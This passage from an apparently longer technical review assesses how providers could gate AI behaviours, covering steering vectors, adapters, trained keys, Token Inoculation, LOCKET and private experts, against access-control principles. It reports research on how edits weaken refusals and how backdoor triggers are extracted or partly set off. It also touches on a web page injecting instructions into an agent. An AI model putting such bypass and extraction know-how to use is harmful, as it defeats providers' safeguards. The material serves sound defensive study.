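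Merging adapters can weaken refusals in a domain that none of them covers, whereas holding capabilities for two files doesn't let a program open a third. The Llama model refused 90.6% of hate speech requests with only the disinformation adapter and 91.5% with only the adapter for sexual content. With both, it refused 68.9%. Tan and colleagues' mathematical analysis explains why this can happen. If each adapter slightly shifts an out-of-domain activation, the merged shift can be as large as the sum of the individual shifts. Other pairs interfered much less. For example, with the hate speech and disinformation adapters combined, the model still refused 95.2% of violence requests.

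### Side effects of harmless edits

All these edits were meant to change refusals. Providers also steer models for ordinary reasons, such as getting output in a particular format, and several 2026 studies found that this steering can weaken refusals by accident.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors from harmless data. One encouraged compliance and was built from 100 everyday instructions paired with refusing and complying replies. The other encouraged output in JSON, a common data format, and was built from 400 instructions with and without a request for JSON. They tested each vector on three small chat models, applying it to every request as a provider might. Attackers could only send prompts.

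Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector, for example, cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 percent. But it also led Llama-3-8B to answer 38.5 percent of 400 plainly worded harmful requests, up from 2 percent. The JSON vector, which has nothing to do with safety, raised the same figure for Llama-2-7B from 0 to 11.5 percent. An automated attack that rewrites requests already succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77 percent of the time, and the compliance vector raised that to 95 percent. Xiong and colleagues report a worst case of up to 99 percent, though the highest individual result they discuss is 95 percent.

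Their explanation is partly geometric. Suppose the model refuses when a score w·h is high enough, where h is the activation and w is a fixed list of numbers that picks out signs of harm. Adding a·v to h changes the score to w·h + a(w·v). If v points partly against w, the score falls for every request, and some harmful ones drop below the threshold. The effect was strongest on the first few tokens, where a model starts to either apologize or answer. The model then tends to continue as it began.

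In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, and measured what share of 100 harmful requests succeeded, with and without two simple attacks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The trait's meaning was a poor predictor of the effect. For instance, steering a model toward coordinating with other AIs made it harder to attack.

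A vector's overlap with the refusal direction did predict the effect. Under one of the attacks, this overlap explained at least 85 percent of the variation in five of the six models, and the larger models were more sensitive to it. That is a worrying sign that these problems may not be confined to small models, although 32 billion parameters is still well short of the frontier.

An edit can also change far more of a model's behavior than its label suggests. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and added the difference to the original as a steering vector. On a benchmark of requests unrelated to coding, the original model had given no coherent harmful answers. With the vector, it gave them to 23 percent of requests, slightly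 more than the fine-tuned model did. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the content of the training data mattered. A provider that built a security firm's grant from examples of vulnerable code could run into the same problem.

Edits that add refusals also make models refuse harmless requests. This matters because, under fail-safe defaults, a provider would block a behavior for everyone and then lift the block for a few. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful requests for each model that the model had answered, and tried to block them with four steering methods. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts with a similar structure or the same alarming words.

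On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST raised refusals of harmful requests from 31.2 to 81.5 percent, but the share of harmless neighbors the model still answered fell from 97.1 to 70.8 percent. For the vaccine laboratory's colleagues without a grant, those neighbors are the ordinary virology questions they should always have been able to ask. The model's score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell by 0.07 points, so a provider that checked only that score would have concluded that the edit did almost no damage.

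### Who holds the permission

None of these papers measures its method against the four properties of a capability, so the judgments that follow are inferences from their results.

The provider's software checks who is asking and then decides which edit to apply, so the laboratory never holds or presents a steering vector as it would a token. Zhang and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues, take the provider's check for granted and assume that nobody tampers with the model or its policies. The trusted computing base therefore includes the login system, the stored vectors or adapters, and all the software that runs the model.

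Unlike a capability on Saltzer and Schroeder's tagged machine, a steering vector works for anyone who knows its numbers and can add them to an activation. An outsider who learned the numbers couldn't use them on a model that the provider hosts, but a person running the model can compute a vector from a few hundred prompts without permission. Authority therefore lies with whoever runs the model. When the weights are public, that can be anyone, and they can also remove the refusals permanently.

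Users can sometimes get the effect of a grant through prompts alone. Impostors in Zhang and colleagues' study still succeeded in 8 to 10 percent of attempts. The automated attack in Xiong and colleagues' experiments succeeded against the unedited Llama models more than 70 percent of the time, so an attacker with that tool would have little need for an exemption from refusal.

Activation edits work best for revocation. Once the provider stops adding the vector, the next run uses the original model. Removing a Palette adapter also leaves the base model unchanged. As with Redell's forwarder, one change cuts off everyone at once, including people who borrowed an account. Revocation fails if an adapter leaks and the base model is public, because the provider can't delete a file from somebody else's computer.

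Activation edits offer almost no confinement. They can influence what the model writes for a user, but they have no effect on an answer once it leaves the server.

### Strength, and better-chosen directions

A provider can't hand out a weaker version of a grant by lowering the strength of the edit. Attenuation is the hardest property to judge, partly because the strength setting looks as if it should provide it. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength of their insecure-code vector, harm didn't rise steadily with strength. The share of coherent harmful answers was 0.32 percent at strength 1, 37.38 percent at 2.5, 12.78 percent at 3 and zero at 5. It fell to zero because the model had become incoherent, not safe, and only 4 of its 313 answers at that strength made enough sense to count. Zhang and colleagues' violation rates also moved up and down, between 0 and 2 percent, as they increased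 the pull toward the user's anchor.

There is good evidence that much of the leakage comes from badly chosen directions. Xiong and colleagues built another compliance vector from 50 harmless requests paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. In one test on Llama-3-8B, plainly worded harmful requests succeeded 5 percent of the time with this vector, 36 percent with the original compliance vector, and 4 percent with no edit. The new vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests, from 2 to 1 percent. In Canesse and colleagues' tests, AlphaSteer, which is designed to preserve ordinary behavior by limiting edits, raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusals of harmful requests from 40.1 to 92.5 percent, while the model still answered 94.2 percent of the harmless neighbors. Palette's advantage over CAST also supports this explanation.

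But the improvements don't carry over reliably from one model to another. With AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 73.8 percent of the harmless neighbors. Removing the known cause of a leak also only partly reduces the leak. When Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that overlapped with the refusal direction, the effect on attack success shrank by only about 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may rebuild what was subtracted.

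A leak of this size may be tolerable for a grant covering a publisher's house rules, but it is harder to accept for virology, where a few wrongly unlocked answers could matter. The provider would at least have to measure the leak for each model and each edit, and Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model again whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes. Merging adapters spares the provider from training one for every combination of domains. But merged adapters can leak more than either one alone, so the provider would still have to test every combination, which means 1,023 tests for ten domains.

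## Training a lock into the model

An activation edit changes how a model handles one request without changing the refusals trained into its weights. A developer can instead train the model, or an adapter attached to it, to refuse a request unless the user is authorized. The main design choice in such a lock is what carries the authorization. It can be a secret the user types, a token that only the provider's software can write, or a record of what each customer may use.

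### A secret in the prompt

In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer protected questions only when the prompt contains a key. The key is 10 tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. An authorized user puts it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The mechanism comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker secretly trains a model to behave differently whenever a trigger appears in its input.

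The training data pairs each question with a preferred response and a rejected one:

- For a protected question with the key, the model should prefer a detailed answer to a refusal.
- For a protected question without the key, it should prefer the refusal.
- For an ordinary question, it should prefer the detailed answer.

Liu and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a common way of teaching a model which of two responses to favor. For a protected question x with the key λ, the loss is:

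L = −log σ( β log [f(y_w | λ, x) / f_ref(y_w | λ, x)] − β log [f(y_l | λ, x) / f_ref(y_l | λ, x)] )

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, f is the model in training and f_ref is a frozen copy from before this training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the copy, more than that of the rejected one. For protected questions, adding the key swaps the preferred and rejected responses, so the model has to learn to base its response on whether the key is present.

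This worked well for medical questions from an online forum. With the key, Llama-3-8B scored 92.5 on them, about the same as a model trained on the same material with no lock (91.8), and its MMLU score fell only from 65.2 to 63.9. Without the key, it refused nearly all of the medical questions.

The lock let more answers through in a test on facts about invented authors, although Liu and colleagues describe the control as strong in both cases. Their published scores are consistent with a test of 400 protected questions asked with the key, the same number asked without it, and 3,600 ordinary questions. If that is right, Llama-2-7B answered about 69 of the 400 questions it should have refused, Llama-3-8B about 43, and Llama-2-13B about 5.

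To test whether outsiders could guess the key, the researchers tried 10 random keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. Thirty guesses are weak evidence. The number of possible keys is a better argument, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 different keys of 10 tokens. But that protects the key only if the whole key is needed to unlock the model. The test couldn't show whether a nearly correct key would work, because a random guess shares almost no tokens with the real one.

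Near misses often activate backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could activate a trained trigger. If part of SudoLM's key sometimes worked, an attacker could search for the key one piece at a time, which is far easier than guessing all 10 tokens at once. More training on near misses would probably help.

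Someone with a copy of the weights may be able to extract the key instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models only the formatting marks that normally precede a user's message and let them continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. The models often wrote out whole training examples, including the trigger. The researchers then searched the output for recurring strings and checked which ones disturbed the model's attention patterns and output as a trigger does. This method recovered a working trigger from 36 of 41 models that had learned to produce a fixed sentence.

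They didn't try it on SudoLM, whose key may be harder to extract because the loss scores only the response, so the model isn't directly trained to write the key. Sampling can also fail. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the hidden trigger, but that trigger was a theme, while SudoLM's key is a fixed string that recurs throughout the training data. Keeping the weights private isn't a complete defense, since *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) found that a model's outputs alone can expose secrets it has memorized.

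The easiest attack is to get the key from someone who has it. A text secret is a bearer token, so it works equally well for the vaccine laboratory, a student who copied it from a shared script and anyone the student sends it to. The provider can't tell these users apart by the key. SudoLM also has only one key, which unlocks everything, so the laboratory can't pass on a key that unlocks less. To cut off one holder, the provider must train in a new key and send it to all the others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed key and two levels of access are limitations, and that a leaked key could lead to misuse.

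A secret in the prompt can still serve as an extra barrier. *Identity Lock* (2025) trains a company's model to respond only to queries that open with certain wake words, so a thief who steals the company's access credentials also needs to know the words. The paper looks for memorable wake words, which tend to be easier to guess. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) allows the service's own software to supply the key, which avoids the sharing problem because the user has no key to leak.

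### A token that only the provider can write

Token Inoculation, developed by Lee and colleagues, uses this kind of key. The developer adds one new token to the model's vocabulary and trains the model to give hazardous answers only after that token. Lee and colleagues assume that the provider hosts the model and controls the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens.

The first of two training stages gives the token a meaning. The researchers took 5,000 documents from a collection of hazardous biology texts and scored each sentence by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation ("plasmid", "CRISPR", "gain-of-function") or to clinical medicine ("patient", "mortality", "outbreak"). They put the token before every sentence that scored above a threshold, about 40 percent of all the sentences, and continued the model's ordinary training on the marked text.

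The second stage fine-tunes the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. The data included 2,000 hazardous questions with the token placed directly before the answer, 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token, and about 7,000 harmless examples. Neither stage trained the model to produce the token, so it shouldn't unlock hazardous answers by generating the token itself.

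On the hazardous biology questions of WMDP-Bio, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 79.2 to 17.9 percent when the token was absent. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model can score below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its general accuracy, an average over biology, virology and the non-technical subjects in MMLU, fell from 79.7 to 74.2 percent. Training on the same refusals and harmless examples, without the marked answers, lowered both scores further, to 1.9 percent on the hazardous questions and 47.9 percent on the general ones. That model refused 97 of the 166 benign virology questions, compared with 33 under Token Inoculation.

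Lee and colleagues think a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it is supposed to withhold. To test this, they varied the share of marked answers that were correct from 30 to 100 percent. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge behind the token refused more selectively, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 training runs). If they are right, this helps a provider that wants to grant the behavior to someone, because the knowledge has to stay in the model anyway.

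In a separate test using the normal chat format, they compared four ways of serving Qwen2.5-14B. All figures are percentages.

| What happens to the token | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Hazardous questions refused | Benign virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's software inserts it | 80.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| It is absent | 10.1 | 86.3 | 25.3 |
| The user types it and the tokenizer recognizes it | 8.2 | 88.8 | 38.0 |
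| The user types it and the tokenizer splits it up | 2.3 | 97.3 | 77.7 |

The top row shows what a vaccine laboratory with a grant would get, and the second shows what everyone else would get. Typing the token makes refusal slightly more likely, because the model has learned to respond to it at the start of its own reply, which comes after the user's text. The provider can also give the public a tokenizer that lacks the token and splits the typed characters into five ordinary pieces. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typed token made the model refuse 99.2 percent of general-knowledge questions as well, so users who tried it would only lose access to ordinary answers.

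This protection depends on the provider controlling the first position of the reply. Some services let callers supply the opening words of the model's answer. A provider using Token Inoculation would have to strip the token from that text or disable the feature.

A user can write the characters of the inoculation token without producing the token, just as copying a capability's digits doesn't produce a capability in Saltzer and Schroeder's tagged memory. The tokenizer and the serving software serve the same function as the processor's special instruction in that system, so both belong to the trusted computing base.

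A processor with tagged memory blocks every access that lacks a genuine capability, while the inoculation token only changes which answers are likely. Without the token, Qwen2.5-14B still answered about 1 in 10 hazardous questions correctly, even without a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals). An attacker can therefore look for another way to get the same answers instead of forging the token. A capability also grants access to one object, whereas this token unlocks the whole hazardous domain. To change what it covers, the provider has to mark the texts and train the model again.

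The provider can strengthen the lock with more refusal training and still open it with the token. Lee and colleagues gave a version that writes out its answers another round of refusal training, this time on jailbreak prompts. It then answered 1.3 percent of the hazardous questions correctly without the token and 43.6 percent with it, close to the original model's 42.7 percent in that format. An ordinary refusal-trained model, which had not been trained to unlock with the token, went through the same round and answered 0.5 percent correctly when the token was inserted.

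The provider's software inserts the token for authorized accounts, so users never hold it and can't copy it or pass it on. They can still share their accounts.

### A lock with no secret

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, dropped the key altogether. They started from a commercial problem: a chatbot company might want to sell features such as mathematics or coding one at a time, and customers who haven't paid shouldn't get them. They set out four requirements for a lock:

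- Effectiveness: the model refuses requests for locked features.
- Utility: the unlocked features work as well as before.
- Robustness: the lock withstands jailbreaks, including those of an attacker who can practice on an identical copy of the locked model. It also withstands people who guess, extract or share credentials.
- Scalability: the provider can lock many features for many customers without the other three getting worse.

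They argued that password locks fail the last two requirements and usually also damage the unlocked features. In LOCKET, the provider keeps one unlocked model and trains a separate adapter to refuse each feature. When a customer logs in, the software looks up which features the customer may use and attaches the adapters for the rest.

To make the refusals hard to jailbreak, He and colleagues used latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's activations directly. A jailbreak has to work by changing activations through text, so an adapter that withstands the worst small change should also withstand many prompts that nobody has written yet. Training goes as follows:

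1. Take a request x for the locked feature, a refusal c and a useful answer r.
2. Search for a shift δ in the activations, no longer than a fixed limit ε, that pushes the model as far as possible toward r and away from c.
3. With that shift in place, adjust the adapter to reduce −log π(c) − log(1 − π(r)), where π is the probability the model gives to a response. This makes the refusal more likely and the useful answer less likely.
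4. Add a penalty for changing the model's responses to ordinary questions, so that the refusals don't spread.

A customer who lacks access to three features needs three adapters at once. Simply adding the adapters together makes the model refuse every prompt with "Sorry, sorry, ...", because each adapter pushes the model toward refusal and the effects add up.

LOCKET therefore limits the strength of the combined adapter. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. In each layer, the software finds the largest spectral norm of any single adapter and multiplies it by a setting τ, which is at most 1, to get a cap. If the norm of the attached adapters' sum exceeds the cap, the software scales the sum down until its norm equals the cap. For example, suppose two adapters have norms of 2 and 3 and their sum has a norm of 4.5. With τ at 0.8, the cap is 0.8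 × 3 = 2.4, and the software multiplies the sum by 2.4/4.5, or about 0.53.

The cap made a large difference. With three features locked and one unlocked, seven of eight standard merging methods nearly destroyed the unlocked feature, and the eighth left the locked ones partly usable. LOCKET kept the unlocked feature at its original accuracy and the locked ones at zero.

The main experiments covered mathematics, database queries, summarization and general knowledge on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on locked features was zero in every combination, which He and colleagues report as a 100 percent refusal rate. No unlocked feature lost more than 7 percentage points. Four kinds of automated attack succeeded in at most 5 percent of attempts, while the strongest succeeded in up to 97 percent of attempts against a password-locked model.

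The loss of 7 points is larger than it sounds, because Llama-3-8B's mathematics accuracy fell from 28 to 21 percent, a quarter of its original level. He and colleagues also chose τ separately for each combination of features, using samples from the test sets. This probably makes the results look better than they are, and it weakens the claim to scalability. They had rejected training a separate model for each combination because N features would need 2^N − 1 models, but retuning τ for each combination requires just as many adjustments, though each takes much less work.

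The locks also began to interfere with each other as more were added. With six or seven features locked, the model still answered 6 to 12 percent of questions correctly in several of the locked subjects. Its accuracy in philosophy, which was not locked, fell from 49 to 34 percent once seven other features were. This was a hard test because most of the added features were closely related subjects from one exam, but virology and the biology around it are closely related too.

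He and colleagues count LOCKET as safe from credential sharing because the model contains no secret for anyone to extract. That is true of the model, but they assume that the provider can already identify its customers, and customers log in with passwords or access keys that they can lend to others. LOCKET moves the sharing problem to the login system, where the provider at least has the usual defenses, such as noticing when one account is in use in two countries.

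In security terms, LOCKET replaces a poor kind of capability with an access-control list. Access to features depends on the customer's identity rather than on holding the right token, so the provider can withdraw one feature from one customer by editing a record. But LOCKET also brings back ambient authority. The software attaches the adapters once per session, so every request in the session can use every feature the customer has paid for, whether or not the task needs it. If a security firm's AI agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to write an exploit, LOCKET won't block the request, because the firm is allowed to ask for exploits.

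### When the lock is missing

LOCKET enforces its list by attaching adapters that lock features of an otherwise open model. If an adapter fails to load, or the software attaches the wrong one, the customer gets a feature that should be locked. A customer with no adapters attached gets every feature. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults instead calls for denying access unless it has been explicitly granted.

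LOCKET's policy fails closed. The software locks every feature that the customer's record doesn't list, so a blank record should produce a fully locked model. However, the mechanism that enforces this policy starts with the features unlocked and has to lock them.

A system that adds exemptions to a model that refuses by default is safer in this respect. If the provider's software fails to insert the inoculation token, the vaccine laboratory gets a refusal and complains. Leaving out SudoLM's key or one of Palette's adapters has the same result.

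*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a system for private records that is also called LOCKET. It uses one adapter trained on the original records and another trained on a version with the personal details masked. A small network reads the first position of the prompt, where the key belongs, and selects the original-records adapter if the key is valid and the masked one otherwise. Later text can't affect the choice, because the model processes that position before anything that follows. If no adapter loads, only the base model remains, which was not trained on the organization's records. *SEQR* (2025) describes an earlier system, AdapterSwap, that also gives users access by adding the adapters they are cleared for.

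The key in Shaaban and Elmahallawy's system is still a bearer token, so a stolen key works until the organization replaces it. But replacing it requires retraining only the small selecting network, whereas SudoLM's key is trained into the whole model.

A provider can't easily store dangerous virology knowledge in a separate adapter, because an ordinary model learns it during its main training. An exemption system therefore fails closed only for behaviors that the underlying model already refuses, just as LOCKET blocks only the features for which its provider has made a lock.

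Starting from refusal also affects people who need no grant. Without its token, Qwen2.5-14B refused a quarter of the benign virology questions in the chat test and a fifth of the general biology ones. LOCKET's base model has no such added refusals, so customers with full access get exactly the original model. That may be the right choice for a company selling access to mathematical ability, where a failed lock costs it a little revenue. For virology or exploits, a wrongly opened lock is much worse than a wrongly refused question, so a provider using LOCKET there should at least have its software confirm that every required adapter is in place before accepting a request.

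## Switching parts of the model off

A trained lock leaves the model's knowledge of virology in parameters that run for every user. Some newer designs instead let the provider switch off some of the parameters for a given run. If the parameters that hold virology are always off for ordinary users, no wording of a request can reach them, much as a program can't open a file it has no reference to. But this only works if the switched-off parameters hold all of the model's knowledge of virology.

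### A dial on the weight matrices

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defined a model's privilege as the internal computation it can reach while handling a request. They divided the control of privilege among three components:

- The monitor collects signals about the request, such as its text or the user's location.
- The allocator applies a rule that turns those signals into a privilege setting, g.
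- The enforcer changes the weights for that run to match g.

The allocator should use as little privilege as possible while keeping the model good enough:

minimize E[g(x)] subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ u₀

Here g(x) is the setting for request x, r scores the answer y from 0 to 1, and u₀ is the average score the provider requires.

Their enforcer is called a Nested Least-Privilege Network. It rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simple terms, each made from one column b and one row a. For an input x, a term computes the single number a·x and adds that multiple of b to the output. The enforcer keeps only the first g terms:

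W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

The number of terms is the rank. At the highest setting, the sum approximates the original matrix.

Dropping terms from an ordinary model ruins it, because its training used only the full matrices. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the factored model. Each training step measures the error at full rank and at a randomly chosen rank, then adjusts the factors to reduce a weighted sum of the two. After this training, the model got worse gradually as the rank fell.

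The tests used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and puzzles such as deciding whether a string of letters contains "aba". On that puzzle, Qwen2.5-0.5B was almost always right at its full rank of 896 and right 78 percent of the time at rank 56. One allocator started at rank 56 and raised the rank step by step whenever the model's output seemed uncertain. This gave 90 percent accuracy at an average rank of 178.

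This is a sensible way to ration computation but an odd way to control access, because the allocator gives more privilege to harder questions, and many dangerous questions are hard. The objective doesn't depend on who is asking. Rauba and colleagues say an allocator could take the user's role into account, but in their experiments it used only the prompt. Since the user writes the prompt, relying on it has the same weakness as trusting a job title typed into a chat.

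Rank is also a poor measure of what a user can get from the model. Cutting the rank of Llama-3.2-1B by 94 percent, from 2,048 to 128, removed almost none of its ability, and it still solved 96 to 98 percent of the puzzles.

In another experiment, more relevant to the vaccine laboratory, Rauba and colleagues lowered the rank in one part of Qwen2.5-0.5B at a time and measured the model's accuracy on five MMLU subjects. Most reductions did little, but a few hurt some subjects much more than others. A search program then tried combinations of up to nine reductions. Its score rewarded accuracy on the subjects to keep, subtracted twice the accuracy on the subjects to suppress, and heavily penalized any loss of more than one percentage point in a kept subject. The program found combinations that suppressed chemistry alone, and others that suppressed chemistry and biology together, with little damage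 to the remaining subjects.

It is encouraging that such settings exist, but the evidence comes from exam questions given to a very small model, and nobody tried to restore the model's chemistry ability.

Rauba and colleagues also tested whether a low rank removes an ability or just hides it. They told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of answering a puzzle about brackets. At ranks of 512 and above, a simple classifier could still read the correct answer from the model's activations. At ranks of 64 and below, the classifier did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the low ranks removed the ability to solve this puzzle. The rank was low throughout the model, which could no longer solve the puzzle even when asked normally. The experiment didn't cover the selective chemistry settings, which leave most of the model at full rank.

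The paper is inconsistent about how much protection this gives. Rauba and colleagues argue in one passage that repeated queries can't recover a suppressed ability unless the allocator raises the setting, but they warn in the impact statement that users may recover it through adaptive prompting or fine-tuning. Relying on the warning is safer, because they also acknowledge that rank is only a proxy for ability and that lowering it in one layer may leave the same knowledge elsewhere.

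### How a lower rank can unlock an answer

A toy example shows that nested ranks don't guarantee attenuation, even though every output that the first g terms can produce lies within the space that g + 1 terms can produce.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose the model refuses whenever the second output is at least as large as the first. The layer has two terms:

- b₁ = (1, 0) and a₁ = (1, 1)
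- b₂ = (0, 1) and a₂ = (0, 3)

For the input (1, 1), the first term computes 1 + 1 = 2 and contributes (2, 0). The second computes 0 + 3 = 3 and contributes (0, 3). At full rank the output is (2, 3), so the model refuses. Lowering the privilege to rank one changes the output to (2, 0), so the model answers the request.

The nesting holds in this example because rank one can produce only points on a line, and that line lies inside the plane available at full rank. But nesting is defined by what the layer could compute if someone could choose the extra terms freely. In a deployed model the extra terms are fixed. Here they produce the refusal, so the enforcer can cut it off like any other computation.

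We don't know how often this happens in real models, because Rauba and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether safety refusals survive at low rank. Adding refusals to the training at random ranks would probably help, but a provider would still have to test every setting it planned to use, because nesting doesn't guarantee attenuation.

Revocation is much easier. The stored factors stay the same, so the provider can lower or restore the setting for the next request.

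### Private experts

The rank dial requires someone to discover what each part of a matrix does. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by adding new parameters and controlling access to them. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores.

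They froze Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, and added 16 private experts to each of two late layers. They then trained the private experts on 8,524 examples of using software tools. The system handles a request as follows:

1. The provider's authorization service attaches a true-or-false value to the request, outside the prompt. If the value is missing or malformed, the system treats the request as unauthorized.
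2. At the two modified layers, the software adds −∞ to the score of every expert that the request may not use.
3. The router picks the highest-scoring experts from those that remain. Authorized requests use only private experts at these layers, and all other requests use only the original ones.

The software applies the mask before the router chooses, so no prompt can talk the router into using a private expert.

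Huang and Singh separated three claims that are easy to run together:

- Non-participation: no private expert runs for an unauthorized request.
- Isolation: training the private experts changes nothing else in the model.
- Usefulness: the private experts improve the model's performance on a stated set of tasks.

The test of non-participation used 64 scenarios in which users claimed to be administrators, authorization data was missing or garbled, or one batch mixed authorized and unauthorized requests. The system should have denied access 96 times across these scenarios, and no private expert ran in any of those 96 cases. The design gives denied requests no route to a private expert, so the test was a search for software bugs. The result is still stronger in kind than the one Zhang and colleagues got with their anchors, because it doesn't depend on how the model responds to wording.

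A comparison with an ordinary adapter shows why the search for bugs was worthwhile. Huang and Singh trained a low-rank adapter of almost exactly the same size and put it behind a switch. Parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times when access was denied, compared with about 2.9 million times when it was allowed. The stray calls had no visible effect on the scores, and the fault may be specific to this implementation. But LOCKET and Palette also rely on software to attach and detach adapters, so their providers would need to check that a detached adapter has stopped running.

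The evidence for isolation is about as good as testing can provide. In three training runs, a digital fingerprint of the original weights stayed the same. Isolation is an advantage over further fine-tuning, which could weaken refusals for everyone.

An auditor can't always confirm from the outputs that only the original model runs when access is denied. In one comparison, the model's answers with access denied differed from an earlier run of the original model on 99 of 100 tasks, even though the weights were identical and no private expert ran. Huang and Singh attribute the differences to running the requests in separate batches. In more controlled runs, the outputs matched exactly.

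The results for usefulness were mixed. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Test | Original model | With private experts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100 tasks similar to the training data | 56.0 | 61.0 | +5.0 |
| Qwen | 75 tasks from a different benchmark | 50.7 | 72.0 | +21.3 |
| Qwen | 160 sealed problems with complex constraints | 15.0 | 14.4 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 100 tasks similar to the training data | 9.0 | 36.0 | +27.0 |

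The gain of 5.0 points comes from only five tasks, so it is weak evidence. The gain of 21.3 points is much more convincing, although the ordinary adapter did nearly as well on that test, scoring 70.7 percent. For the sealed test, Huang and Singh fixed every choice in advance and opened the problems only once. The private experts made essentially no difference on the sealed test.

The sealed test also shows that this grant can take away some of what a user already has as well as add to it. Authorized requests lose the original experts at two layers. With the private experts, the model solved three problems that the original had failed but failed four that the original had solved. By contrast, a program that receives a capability for a second file keeps its access to the first.

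Attenuation is hardly possible, because authorization opens either the whole private pool or none of it. Huang and Singh didn't test several private pools with different permissions.

Revocation, however, works very well. When access was allowed, denied and allowed again, the third run reproduced the first exactly. Models save intermediate values from earlier in a conversation to avoid repeating work. If a user loses access halfway through, these values could carry the private experts' work into later answers, so the software labels each value with the permission it was made under and rejects it if the permission has changed. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires this kind of recheck.

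All of this depends on a large trusted computing base, including the identity service, the routing code and the software that manages saved values. Huang and Singh didn't analyze leaks through timing or memory use, which are closely related to Lampson's covert channels.

For virology, private experts have the same limit as separate adapters. They only control access to what they have been taught, and the public part of the model has already learned virology. Huang and Singh caution that denying access doesn't show that the public model lacks the ability.

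### Growing an ability in a removable part

To keep virology out of the public part, the developer has to intervene during the main training. For each training example, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce the model's error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these adjustments depending on the example's content. The whole model still runs on virology text, but only a chosen region learns from it. After training, the developer can delete that region.

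In a small experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined the learning for the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. The result was imprecise. The words most closely tied to that number afterwards included "California" but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed.

Absorption happens when a region that has learned something useful also helps with related text that nobody labeled. The region reduces the error on that text, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn the same thing. This is very helpful when labels are incomplete, but it also means that a granted region can contain more than its label describes.

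They then tried virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "genome", to a small region in the first eight layers. Deleting the region raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers. The loss on ordinary web text rose even more, by 1.94, so the deletion had damaged the whole model.

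Brief training on web text repaired most of the general damage. Cloud and colleagues then trained the model on two of the biology papers, as an attacker might. The loss on hazardous biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. This shows that the region held some virology that the rest of the model lacked, but removing the region was far from a clean way to switch that knowledge off.

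Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation cleaner. Their method applies a different rule to each kind of training text:

- Text labeled as restricted updates only the dedicated weights.
- Text that is clearly general runs with the dedicated weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model normally.

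In one experiment, a model with 254 million parameters was trained on English Wikipedia, with biology treated as restricted. At any given level of performance on general topics, deleting the weights dedicated to biology left the model worse at biology than leaving biology articles out of its training did. This held even against a stricter filter that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Articles with other labels also contain some biology, and the dedicated weights absorbed part of it. The method required about 5 percent more computing.

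The biology was also fairly hard to restore. Fine-tuning took 350 steps, as many as with the stricter filter, to bring the model back to the level of one trained on everything. A model that had supposedly unlearned biology after ordinary training took only 50 steps.

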